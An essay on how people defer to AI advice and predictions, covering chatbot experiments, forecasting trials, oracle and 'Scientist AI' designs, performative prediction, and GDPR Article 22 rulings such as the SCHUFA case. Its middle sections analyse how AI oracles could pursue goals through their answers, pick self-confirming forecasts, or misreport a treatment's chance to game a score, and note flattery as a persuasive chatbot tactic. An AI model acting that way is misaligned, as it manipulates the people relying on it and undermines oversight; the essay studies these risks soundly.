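Shaw and Nave count it as surrender whenever a participant adopted the chatbot's wrong answer. But some participants may have read the explanation, checked it badly and found it convincing, which means they reasoned poorly rather than not at all. Participants also had little reason to expect a well-known chatbot to be wrong half the time. Someone who solves fewer than half of such puzzles alone is sensible to follow a source she believes is usually right, and Shaw and Nave accept that surrender isn't always irrational.

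For some answers, then, the chatbot did replace the person's own thinking. But these were puzzles with one right answer, and solving them didn't require people to weigh what they valued. The experiments show that people may let a machine settle a question of fact, and they might do the same before making a decision that is entirely their own.

### Losing the option of "I don't know"

A person who doesn't know enough to decide can often wait. A loan officer, for example, can ask for more documents or pass the file to a colleague. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tests whether people still use such options when AI offers an answer.

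In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that people rarely write about online and used a language model that nearly always answered incorrectly. In most experiments, participants could choose whether to see the AI's answer, but in the last one it appeared automatically.

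| Share of questions on which participants declined to answer | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Live chatbot, on request | 36% | 6% |
| Prepared wrong answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| On request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| On request, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| Shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

One experiment, which is not in the table, also asked participants how confident they were. When no money was at stake, participants without AI reported an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100 and were right 28% of the time, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. Those with AI greatly overestimated their accuracy, reporting an average confidence of 75.9 when they were right only 10% of the time.

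When participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they asked the AI less often and were right more often. They admitted ignorance much less often when AI was available, whether or not money was at stake, and money made them admit it only modestly more often, if at all. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted instead that money would encourage people to admit ignorance, but less so when AI was available.

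Marcoccia and colleagues go too far when they argue that, because the advice was wrong, participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. Participants didn't know it was wrong. When the researchers put the questions to leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. A participant who assumed an AI would know about a famous film was making a reasonable guess about AI in general, even though this particular AI gave wrong advice.

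The stronger finding comes from the last experiment, where the AI's answers appeared automatically. People who ask an AI a question have already decided that they want an answer, but these participants had made no such choice, and hardly any of them declined to answer. They stopped saying "I don't know" even though that option was still open to them, unlike a candidate left off a shortlist.

### Learning when to distrust the machine

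These experiments don't show whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people do learn this, but only if someone tells them when the adviser was wrong.

Participants first answered 30 difficult questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The model was instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth question tested how much the model's record affected participants' trust.

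When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, participants showed no sign of having learned from four bad arguments in a row that a model was giving wrong answers. The model that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48%, a difference that was not statistically reliable.

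Trust in the models tended to start high and fall when they proved wrong, rather than build up as they proved right. In the fourth experiment, language models persuaded people 83% of the time, while human advisers did so 65% of the time. A good record also helped the models more than it helped the humans. Conversations persuaded people considerably more than a bare statement of the answer, and flattery was the advisers' tactic most strongly associated with success.

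Participants could consider the model's arguments, so being persuaded did not always mean that the model had replaced their judgment. But the arguments protected them less than one might hope, because true claims were more persuasive than false ones only when participants had been confident in their first answer.

Many institutions resemble the groups without feedback. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults. The first experiment used 123 psychology students and questions on which people, on average, did no better than guessing, so experienced loan officers might detect bad advice sooner. But they would need some other evidence, such as the callers and family records that the workers in Allegheny County had.

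### What people hand over in ordinary conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined what people ask for when they, rather than an experimenter, choose the questions. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Another Claude model rated the conversations so that no one had to read users' messages.

Researchers looked for chatbot conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The value judgments category covers users who hand moral judgments to the chatbot, and the actions category covers those who hand over decisions or actions that depend on their values. A user might ask whether her partner is treating her badly, accept the chatbot's verdict and then send him a message it wrote.

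Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

In the conversations that raised concern about value judgments, nearly all users had asked for a verdict, such as by asking "am I wrong?", and they rarely argued with the answer. Users who left actions to the chatbot often asked for exact wording and accepted it unchanged. Some of the distorted beliefs resembled forecasts. The chatbot sometimes gave precise answers about things nobody could know, and common subjects included other people's thoughts and future events.

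People can ask a general chatbot to weigh the outcomes as well as predict them, and some do, which complicates the argument that machines predict while people supply the values. The chatbot then gives a recommendation, and a user who accepts it without thinking has handed over more of the decision than the loan officer who accepts a figure of 14%.

The study provides much less evidence of how often this does harm. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion, because a conversation rarely shows what a user really values or does next. They found about 50 cases in which users sent messages that the chatbot had written or coached and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They detected no cases in which a user's value judgment had clearly been distorted, but they could detect one only if the user said so in the same conversation.

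Another reason for caution is that Anthropic was studying its own product. The ratings came within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is not a very demanding test on a four-level scale. The share of conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion seems to have risen between late 2024 and late 2025, but this finding covers only conversations where users chose to give feedback, and the kind of people who do so may have changed. Users also rated conversations with this potential more positively than average. That could mean chatbots flatter people into dependence, or that people sometimes want someone else to decide.

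### Forecasters with AI help

The chatbot experiments used puzzles and trivia, but researchers have also given AI help to people making forecasts. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 people forecast real events with the help of a language model. They instructed one version of the model to reason like a superforecaster, and another to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar events happen). A control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

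Surprisingly, the deliberately flawed version of the model improved people's accuracy about as much as the good one, by roughly a quarter compared with the control group. When the researchers left out one unusual question, the good version helped more, but the flawed one still helped considerably. People may have benefited from discussing the question with the model as well as from its forecast, in which case the model informed their forecasts even when its own was poor. The trial did not test what participants would have decided using their forecasts.

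A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better on average than people without it, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and there were signs of gains in tasks that involved creating content. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either alone, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. Someone who overrides a more accurate AI therefore usually makes the result worse, unless they can tell when it is wrong.

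Later studies have mostly added exceptions to this average. In the wildfire game, players who chose among an AI's top options did slightly better than the AI alone, which was already far better than unaided players. Grimon and Mills see their result as consistent with the meta-analysis, because the social workers had information that the algorithm lacked and understood what went into the score. Their algorithm also predicted foster care, while the trial judged the teams by how many children came to harm. When a forecast is about something other than the goal, people can improve the decision even if they don't improve the forecast.

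The meta-analysis covers research published up to mid-2023, when few studies had tested conversational AI. Newer chatbot experiments show that people with access to an AI that is often wrong can do worse than if they had worked alone. But the researchers made their AI wrong on purpose, so the results don't show how often ordinary users do worse by asking a chatbot.

### When people defer and when they judge for themselves

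People given scores in courts and child-welfare offices still largely made their own decisions, while people using chatbots often deferred to them. The kind of question may partly explain this difference. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found excessive trust in programs for tasks such as flying an aircraft or diagnosing an illness, where people could in principle find out the truth now. They have mostly found excessive distrust, known as algorithm aversion, when programs forecast what people will do. All such forecasts are sometimes wrong, and people who have seen a program make mistakes may prefer a human even when the human makes more. More accurate forecasts could reduce this distrust, since people generally rely more on systems they have seen perform well.

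People's ability to judge independently seems to depend most on having information the machine lacks. The hotline workers heard the caller, and the child-protection teams discussed what had changed in the family. Someone answering a question about a film she barely remembers has nothing to check the AI's answer against. Timely feedback can partly make up for not having such information, as it did for the participants who learned after each conversation whether their adviser had been right.

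People also defer more when they are short of time or the task is complex, and less when they expect to answer to others for the result, according to earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review. The effect of accountability probably depends on what people have to answer for. A judge who must justify a bad outcome has a reason to check the forecast, but if she has to justify only her departures from it, following it is safer. Paying people for accuracy makes them defer less to wrong answers, but the payments in these experiments were tiny and never eliminated that deference.

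People who rely on AI may gradually lose the skill to check its answers, even if they still have the time and authority to disagree. Shaw and Nave cite evidence from endoscopy that doctors who had worked with AI became worse at spotting problems without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students who used generative AI for mathematics retained less knowledge, which did not happen with calculators. It attributes the difference to calculators doing the arithmetic but leaving the reasoning to the student.

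Departing from a forecast does not always improve the decision. The Kentucky judges did so in ways that widened a racial gap, and some of the child-protection teams' gains came from deciding against an investigation because the score was low. In the better cases, people depart from the forecast more often when it is wrong or misses something that matters.

The loan officer with the 14% forecast has few of the advantages that make this possible. She gets no feedback on her refusals, and if she never meets the applicant, she has little information that the model lacks. She would need unusual confidence to depart from the score, and she couldn't learn from her work whether that confidence was justified.

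## Can an AI that only predicts leave decisions to people?

The loan officer tends to follow the score because she has little to check it against. Some AI safety researchers want to keep decisions with people by building AI that only answers questions. They are mostly concerned with systems far more capable than a credit model, which could do great damage if they pursued goals of their own. But the proposal matters for the loan officer too, because these researchers assume that a machine can predict without deciding.

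### Tools and oracles

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early version of the proposal in 2012. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. The forum post *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions, in which both kinds of AI calculate which action would maximise some quantity P. An agent then performs that action, while a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely effects and other actions that would do well. His example, reposted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes much better than he does but doesn't pursue a goal. A driver who dislikes the route can take another.

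In the forum post's example, someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering. The AI might come up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. An AI agent might carry out the first, but a person who read both would presumably choose the second.

Karnofsky's tool makes recommendations as well as forecasts, because it ranks actions by P. The value judgement is the user's own if she chose P and understood what P leaves out. For example, a driver who asks for the fastest route may not realise that it passes a school at closing time.

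Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examine an "oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions. They review ways of controlling one and find that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. An oracle might still have goals and could pursue them through its answers.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", an AI meant never to develop goals. It could speed up research, check the actions of other AI systems and help people build more capable AI safely. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design in more detail.

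Most training text records what somebody claimed, and a model that learns to imitate it may also pick up the writers' aims. Bengio and colleagues would start by relabeling the data so that a claim from a Flat Earth website appears as something the website published, not as a fact. The predictor then separately estimates how likely the claim is to be true.

The design also rules out training that rewards an answer for what happens after someone uses it. Developers often train chatbots, by contrast, on people's ratings, which rewards answers for their effect on the rater. A Scientist AI could still forecast that publishing a figure would cause a panic, but its training would not reward it for causing or preventing one.

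Finally, a guardrail checks each answer before release. It withholds the answer if giving it would raise the natural logarithm of the odds of a specified harm by a set threshold or more, compared with not answering. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail withholds an answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, because the logarithm rises by 0.70. It releases an answer that raises the chance from 40% to 50%, because the logarithm rises by only 0.41. Yet the second answer adds ten times as many percentage points of risk. Bengio and colleagues say that people should define the harm because that is a question of values, but setting the threshold and using odds instead of percentage points are value judgments too.

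Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of the harm too far even behind the guardrail. That chance is at most

C × R

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous, before training, in any group with similar training error. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a predictor would have to make many coordinated mistakes to cause a complex harm, and that C is small because training never rewards such mistakes. But nobody can calculate either number in practice, and the claim that R is tiny is still a conjecture. They also say what the relabelling must achieve but don't give a finished method for it, and their theorem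 doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor.

*AI Safety* (2026) describes how such a predictor could supervise an AI agent. If the agent proposed installing a software patch, the predictor would forecast the consequences, and other software would allow the installation only if the forecast met preset safety thresholds. This may be a good way to control the agent, but no person decides whether to install the patch, because people have only chosen a threshold rule, like the bank's 10% cut-off.

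### Turning a tool into an agent

Karnofsky's two definitions differ in only one step, so a user can turn a tool into an agent by adding a program that carries out whatever the tool reports. Users often have good reasons to do this. For example, a trading firm that waits for someone to read each recommendation will lose to one that doesn't. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, makes this argument. Bengio and colleagues accept part of it, saying that a system as a whole can be an agent even if the predictor inside it is not. A firm could require a person to approve every trade, but she would have only formal authority if she approved everything.

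Critics also argue that finding a good answer already involves choosing. According to *oracle ai*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, they reason that an oracle could believe many things, very few of them correct, so it must have some way to select the correct ones. On this view, every oracle pursues the goal of having correct beliefs.

This shows that an oracle selects beliefs, but choosing an answer because it fits the evidence is different from choosing it for its effects. A program can settle on 14% because the repayment records support that estimate, without any preference about whether the bank lends.

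The argument is stronger against Karnofsky's tool, because that tool searches through possible plans. If a minister asks how to cut hospital waiting times and the tool shows her five plans out of millions, it has chosen her shortlist, and she will never see the plan it ranked sixth. If she instead names a plan and asks how it would affect waiting times, the tool has much less to choose.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

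Even a predictor that selects answers only for accuracy can have a choice to make, because publishing a forecast can change the outcome. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a forecast that a disease will spread. The forecast leads to drastic public health measures, so the disease spreads less and the forecast looks wrong afterwards. Researchers call such predictions "performative". A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts.

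Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Readers see the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their own. If the newspaper publishes a probability p, the actual chance of a bank run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

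I used this formula to calculate what happens after each forecast in the table. The last column gives the expected Brier score, where lower is better.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.188 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecasts of 10% and 90% are both self-confirming, since each is exactly right once readers react to it. They also have the same expected score, so the newspaper can't choose between them on accuracy. (The forecast of 60% is self-confirming too, but it scores worse because the outcome is harder to predict.) Whatever selects the forecast therefore largely determines what happens to the banks. Across 100 such banks, publishing 90% instead of 10% would lead to about 80 more bank runs.

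Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide the standard definitions. Let E(a, b) be the average error of model b on the outcomes that follow when people act on the predictions of model a. Then:

- Model a is *performatively stable* if E(a, a) ≤ E(a, b) for every model b. No other model would predict better, given how people have reacted to a.
- Model a is *performatively optimal* if E(a, a) ≤ E(b, b) for every model b. No other model would do better once people had reacted to that model instead.

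In the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are stable, but 100% is optimal, so a predictor that chose its forecasts to get the best score would announce that a run is certain. This would slightly exaggerate the risk and cause most of the runs it predicted. Gwern's essay lists this general danger among the problems with oracles, which can make questions easier to answer by changing the world.

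A stable forecast isn't necessarily a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that methods for finding stable models can sometimes lead to the model with the worst performative error. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that the data a stable predictor brings about can't show that the predictor isn't the best. A newspaper that published a 90% chance of a run for each bank would see runs at about 90% of them and could easily conclude that it had been right to warn people.

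### Can better scoring fix this?

Oesterheld and colleagues examined whether a different scoring rule would make honest forecasts score best. They considered every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning any rule under which an honest forecast has the best expected score if forecasts don't affect outcomes. They proved that under each of these rules, a dishonest forecast scores best in some situations, even when only one honest forecast is possible.

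If there are only two possible outcomes and a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect them, a specially designed scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as desired. But the rule has to penalise errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might have millions of dollars at stake near a probability of two-thirds and only a few cents near one-half. The rule also still favours either the highest or the lowest of the self-confirming forecasts. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honesty in every such situation.

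Another approach is to train the predictor to match outcomes as if its forecasts did not affect them. If the newspaper published 50%, found that the true chance was 47.6%, published that and kept adjusting, it would end up at 10%. If it started at 70%, it would end up at 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues think this is probably safer than rewarding the best score, because the predictor is honest and does not pick the forecast to serve a goal. But what happens to the banks then depends on the number the newspaper started with.

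The newspaper could also ask its AI how likely a run would be if nobody saw the forecast. The 2025 proposal for Scientist AI suggests limiting the system to such counterfactual questions as one way to reduce its influence. The AI would then have no self-confirming forecasts to choose from. But if the answer were 20%, publishing it would lower the actual chance to 15.8%, so the newspaper would have to publish a somewhat inaccurate figure or keep it private.

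In Bengio and colleagues' design, if several forecasts are self-confirming, the software around the predictor chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as which leads to the least harm. In the bank example, it would presumably publish the 10% forecast. This seems right, and much better than leaving the result to chance. But the software would still be deciding to prevent a bank run, using a rule that people wrote.

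### Steering with the truth

A source can also steer people with true information when its forecasts don't affect the facts. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow show this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with an example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He has to report what his investigation finds, and the judge knows exactly how it works, but the prosecutor can choose its design.

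Suppose there are 100 defendants. Without an investigation, the judge would acquit them all. After a perfect investigation, she would convict only the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with a less informative test that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40.

| Investigation | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
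| Perfect | 30 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60 | 70 |

Half of the 60 people the test implicates are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict all 60. Although nobody lies to her and she reasons perfectly, she gets no more verdicts right than she would have without any investigation. Similarly, the voter in Romer and Rosenthal's model ended up hardly better off than with the fallback budget.

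The prosecutor's power depends on the judge's standard. The largest share of defendants he can get convicted is the share who are guilty divided by the probability of guilt she requires. Since 30% of defendants are guilty, he could get only 30/90, or about 33%, convicted if she required 90%.

A company that sells forecasts could do the same to a bank. Suppose 14 of 100 applicants will default, and the company knows which ones. The bank gains 200 from each repaid loan and loses 1,800 on each default, so it lends at a risk of up to 10%. The company earns a fee for every loan. It reports a 100% risk for five of the future defaulters and groups the other nine with the 86 people who will repay. It reports a 9.5% risk for everyone in that group, which is accurate for the group as a whole.

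The bank makes 95 loans. It gains 200 on each of the 86 that are repaid and loses 1,800 on each of the 9 that aren't, so it earns 1,000 in total. If the company had reported everything it knew, the bank would have made only the 86 good loans and earned 17,200. The forecasts come true at the stated rates, so checking those rates wouldn't reveal the problem.

These examples assume that whoever designs the information has their own aims and fully controls what the other person can find out. The judge would do better if the defence could also order tests. A test that separated the 30 innocent people from the 30 guilty ones would free all the innocent ones, so their lawyers would want it. The bank could ask for each applicant's own risk instead of a group average, or compare the company's forecasts with a competitor's.

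A predictor with no stake in the outcome would have no reason to group applicants in this way, but its owner might, and someone else might do it only to keep the screen simple. Bengio and colleagues' theorem covers goals that arise inside the predictor, not the aims of people who decide which of its forecasts others see.

### Letting forecasts choose the policy

The economist Robin Hanson would openly use forecasts to decide which policies become law. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), he describes a system of government called "futarchy". Citizens would elect representatives to define a measure of national welfare, perhaps one combining income, health and leisure. Betting markets would then be used to estimate how each proposed policy would affect that measure. A policy would become law if estimated welfare was clearly higher with it than without it.

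The markets would use conditional bets. For example, a trader might buy a ticket that pays more the higher welfare is in ten years, but refunds her if the government doesn't adopt a proposed policy. The ticket's price then shows how much welfare traders expect if the government adopts the policy. A second ticket covers the case in which the government doesn't adopt it.

Futarchy fits the replacement view, because forecasts determine which policies are adopted and people decide only how to measure success. Voters still make an important decision, but they make it in advance and in general terms, like the finance department that set the bank's cut-off. If the measure left out something they cared about, such as how a policy treated a small minority, no later step would correct the omission. Somebody also has to decide which policies get a prediction market.

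#### Conditional forecasts and causes

Critics object that a conditional forecast doesn't show what a policy would cause. Suppose a company's board is deciding whether to replace its chief executive. The company is either healthy or in trouble, with equal probability, and only the board knows which. The share price will be:

| | Keep her | Replace her |
|---|---|---|
| **Healthy** | 100 | 95 |
| **In trouble** | 40 | 60 |

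Traders expect the board to replace her only if the company is in trouble, so they will pay 100 for a share if she stays and 60 if she goes. If the company is in trouble, replacing her raises the share price by 20. For someone who doesn't know whether the company is in trouble, replacing her still raises the average price from 70 to 77.5. Someone who read the traders' prices as effects would wrongly conclude that replacing her costs 40 a share.

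One fix is to base the decision on the market prices. If no trader knew the company's state, the prices would be 70 and 77.5, and the company would correctly replace her. But it would lose the benefit of the board's knowledge, since the board's own choices lead to an average of 80. Defenders of futarchy suggest letting insiders trade so that prices reflect what they know. If some traders have private information, though, the problem can return. A market result that triggers her replacement may be a sign of trouble, and other traders should account for that in the prices they pay.

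A cleaner solution is for the company to let a random draw decide in a small share of cases and cancel all bets in the others. Whether she was replaced in those cases would then not depend on the company's state, and prices would settle at 70 and 77.5. But the company would sometimes have to let a lottery decide who runs it, and few governments would accept choosing a national policy that way.

#### Forecasts that nobody can check

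Another difficulty is that nobody learns what would have happened under the options not taken. Suppose a doctor asks a program how likely each of two treatments is to cure a patient, and always gives whichever has the higher forecast. The true chances are 60% for treatment A and 10% for treatment B. The developers can score only the forecast for the treatment she gives.

If the program reports both chances accurately, she gives treatment A, and the program's expected Brier score is 0.24. If it reports 5% for A and 10% for B, she gives treatment B, and its expected score improves to 0.09 because B's outcome is easier to predict. The false figure for A doesn't affect the score because A isn't given, and the patient's chance of a cure falls from 60% to 10%.

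Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) reports that Othman and Sandholm proved a general impossibility result in 2010 about using conditional forecasts to choose the best action. The paper also describes three fixes.

Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that decision-makers can get accurate conditional forecasts if they choose at random, with every option having some chance of being chosen. In the example, the doctor would sometimes have to give treatment B. Giving B less often protects patients but leaves the developers fewer cases in which to catch a false forecast about B.

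Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2020 that the expert can instead choose the action and receive a reward in proportion to how well it turns out, so the expert gains most by choosing the best treatment. But the expert then makes the decision that the doctor was trying to keep. If the expert is a machine, this also rewards it for its effects on the world, which Bengio and colleagues want to rule out.

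Hudson's own solution is to have several predictors compete, so that each gains only by doing better than the others. Suppose a second program reports the treatments' chances honestly. If the first program gets the doctor to choose B by understating A, both have forecast 10% for B, so neither gains. If she chooses A anyway, the first program does much worse than the second. The first program therefore gains nothing by steering her towards the more predictable treatment, and she can give the better one without a lottery.

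This seems the most promising fix for someone who wants forecasts but still wants to make the decision. It gives less protection if both programs make the same mistake about treatment A, which is quite possible if they learned from the same data. Nobody would then give treatment A, and neither program would fall behind the other.

### Which designs leave the choice with people

Even if an AI can only make predictions, someone still has to choose the questions, the options and the form of the answers. When several different forecasts would each come true if made, someone or something also has to choose among them. People keep the decision only if a person accountable for the result can see and change those choices.

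Suppose a banking regulator has a predictor like the newspaper's. The system leaves the choice to her if it reports that either 10% or 90% would come true once published, then waits for her to decide what to announce. If software automatically publishes the less harmful figure, the people who wrote that rule have made the choice, and they can defend or change the rule. But if developers adjust the system until its forecasts match the outcomes, what happens to the bank depends on where the adjustment started, and the regulator sees only an accurate forecast.

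An AI that withholds a forecast is also making a choice. Bengio and colleagues assume in their analysis that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and say that cases where silence is risky need separate treatment. A regulator who could have stopped a run if she had known about it would want to know that the system had withheld a forecast.

For ordinary decisions, it helps if people list the options themselves and ask the system what each would cause. The system should flag options nobody has tried, because no past results support its forecasts for them. A bank officer who sees an individual's risk and has the right to ask for more detail can judge more for herself than one who sees a group average that someone else designed.

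Written thresholds are better than hidden ones because people can argue about a number they can see. But few people told that a guardrail's limit is 0.5 would know which increases in risk it allows. Developers could publish worked examples next to the threshold so the people who approve it know what they are agreeing to.

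## Where the law draws the line

Designers can choose how much to leave to people, but some laws limit that choice. Article 22 of the GDPR, for example, restricts significant decisions made by software alone. Those restrictions don't apply if a person made the decision, so companies have a reason to say that one did. Courts have had to work out when that is true.

### A credit score that counted as a decision

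The leading case began when a lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in the court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit-scoring company SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and outlined how it calculated scores, but it treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

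That last point is the narrowing view, and the company making it stood to benefit. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether Article 22 covered SCHUFA's scoring.

Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, reprints the judgment of 7 December 2023 with a commentary. The court found three conditions in Article 22 and held that SCHUFA's scoring met them all:

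1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.
3. The decision must have legal effects for the person or affect her in a similarly significant way. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases if the score was too low.

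The court concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with someone. According to Noguera, companies had previously assumed that Article 22 didn't apply if a person took the final step. The court found a decision earlier in the process, at SCHUFA, where no person was involved, so it didn't have to ask how carefully the bank employee had looked at OQ's application.

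The court's other argument was that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. People who face an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", but OQ couldn't have demanded this from SCHUFA under that reading. She might have been able to demand it from the lender, but lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The court also worried that companies could get around Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

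In February 2025, the same court ruled on what this information can include. An automated credit check had prevented a customer in Austria from getting a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company had actually used the personal data, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough.

The gap is a good reason to give people rights against SCHUFA, but it isn't evidence that SCHUFA chose to refuse the loan. SCHUFA could not have lent OQ the money, so it did not choose between lending and refusing. The court was interpreting the word "decision" in a law meant to protect people, where the word can reasonably cover more than it does in ordinary speech, so someone who thinks the bank decided can still accept the ruling.

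The ruling didn't ban credit scores. Article 22 allows automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. The Wiesbaden court doubted that the relevant German law met the requirements. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the case went back to that court to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the decision to refuse OQ, whether an exception applied, and whether SCHUFA had met the GDPR's other requirements.

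### How strongly is "strongly"?

The rate at which a bank refuses applicants with low scores can't show how strongly it draws on the score. Suppose a bank refuses 196 of 200 such applicants. Low scores often go with missed payments, which the bank's officers can also see in the file. If the officers would have refused 190 of the 200 without seeing any scores, the scores added only six refusals. Similarly, an override rate couldn't distinguish Mara, who read the files, from Tom, who didn't.

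The Court of Justice accepted the Wiesbaden court's finding and did not ask for such a comparison. That may have been sensible, because an applicant cannot find out what the bank would have done without her score. But the ruling gives later courts little guidance on how to measure a lender's reliance on a score.

The same bank might also refuse 300 of the 800 applicants with good scores after its officers look at their incomes. The score would not have determined those refusals. So the same formula could produce a decision about applicants with low scores but only a piece of evidence about the rest.

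*To Score Is to Decide* (Nathan Genicot, Verfassungsblog, 2023) raises a similar problem, which is that the same credit score can be a decision when one lender uses it but not when another does. It is a decision if the lender refuses everybody below a cut-off, but not if the lender treats it as one factor among several. Landlords, employers and insurers also use credit scores, each in their own way. SCHUFA may not know whether a score it produces will be a decision, yet the GDPR requires it to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data.

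Genicot welcomes the ruling despite this. One solution he suggests is to treat every credit agency's score as a decision, however it is later used. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which makes agencies disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how anyone uses the scores.

The American approach seems better for giving people explanations, because the agency knows its duties in advance and nobody has to prove how much a lender relied on a score. It would be a poor basis for a ban, because it would prohibit a score as a "decision" even when the lender ignored it and the applicant was unaffected. An agency could reduce the uncertainty about how much lenders rely on its scores by requiring them to say how they use them, although they would have an incentive to understate their reliance.

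### When the person at the end counts

The bank in the 14% example uses its own model and could explain the score itself, so the argument about a gap in protection doesn't apply. The question is then whether the officer's refusal was based solely on automated processing, even though she signed it.

In guidelines first issued in 2017, European data protection regulators say that human oversight must be more than a token gesture, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. If someone routinely applies a profile without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. The officer's formal right to approve a loan does not meet this test on its own.

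The Court of Appeal in Amsterdam applied similar reasoning to Uber in April 2023. Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud, and it said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic. Such cases therefore depend largely on who has to prove what the reviewers did, because the company has that information and drivers see only the message closing their accounts.

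### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's explanation.

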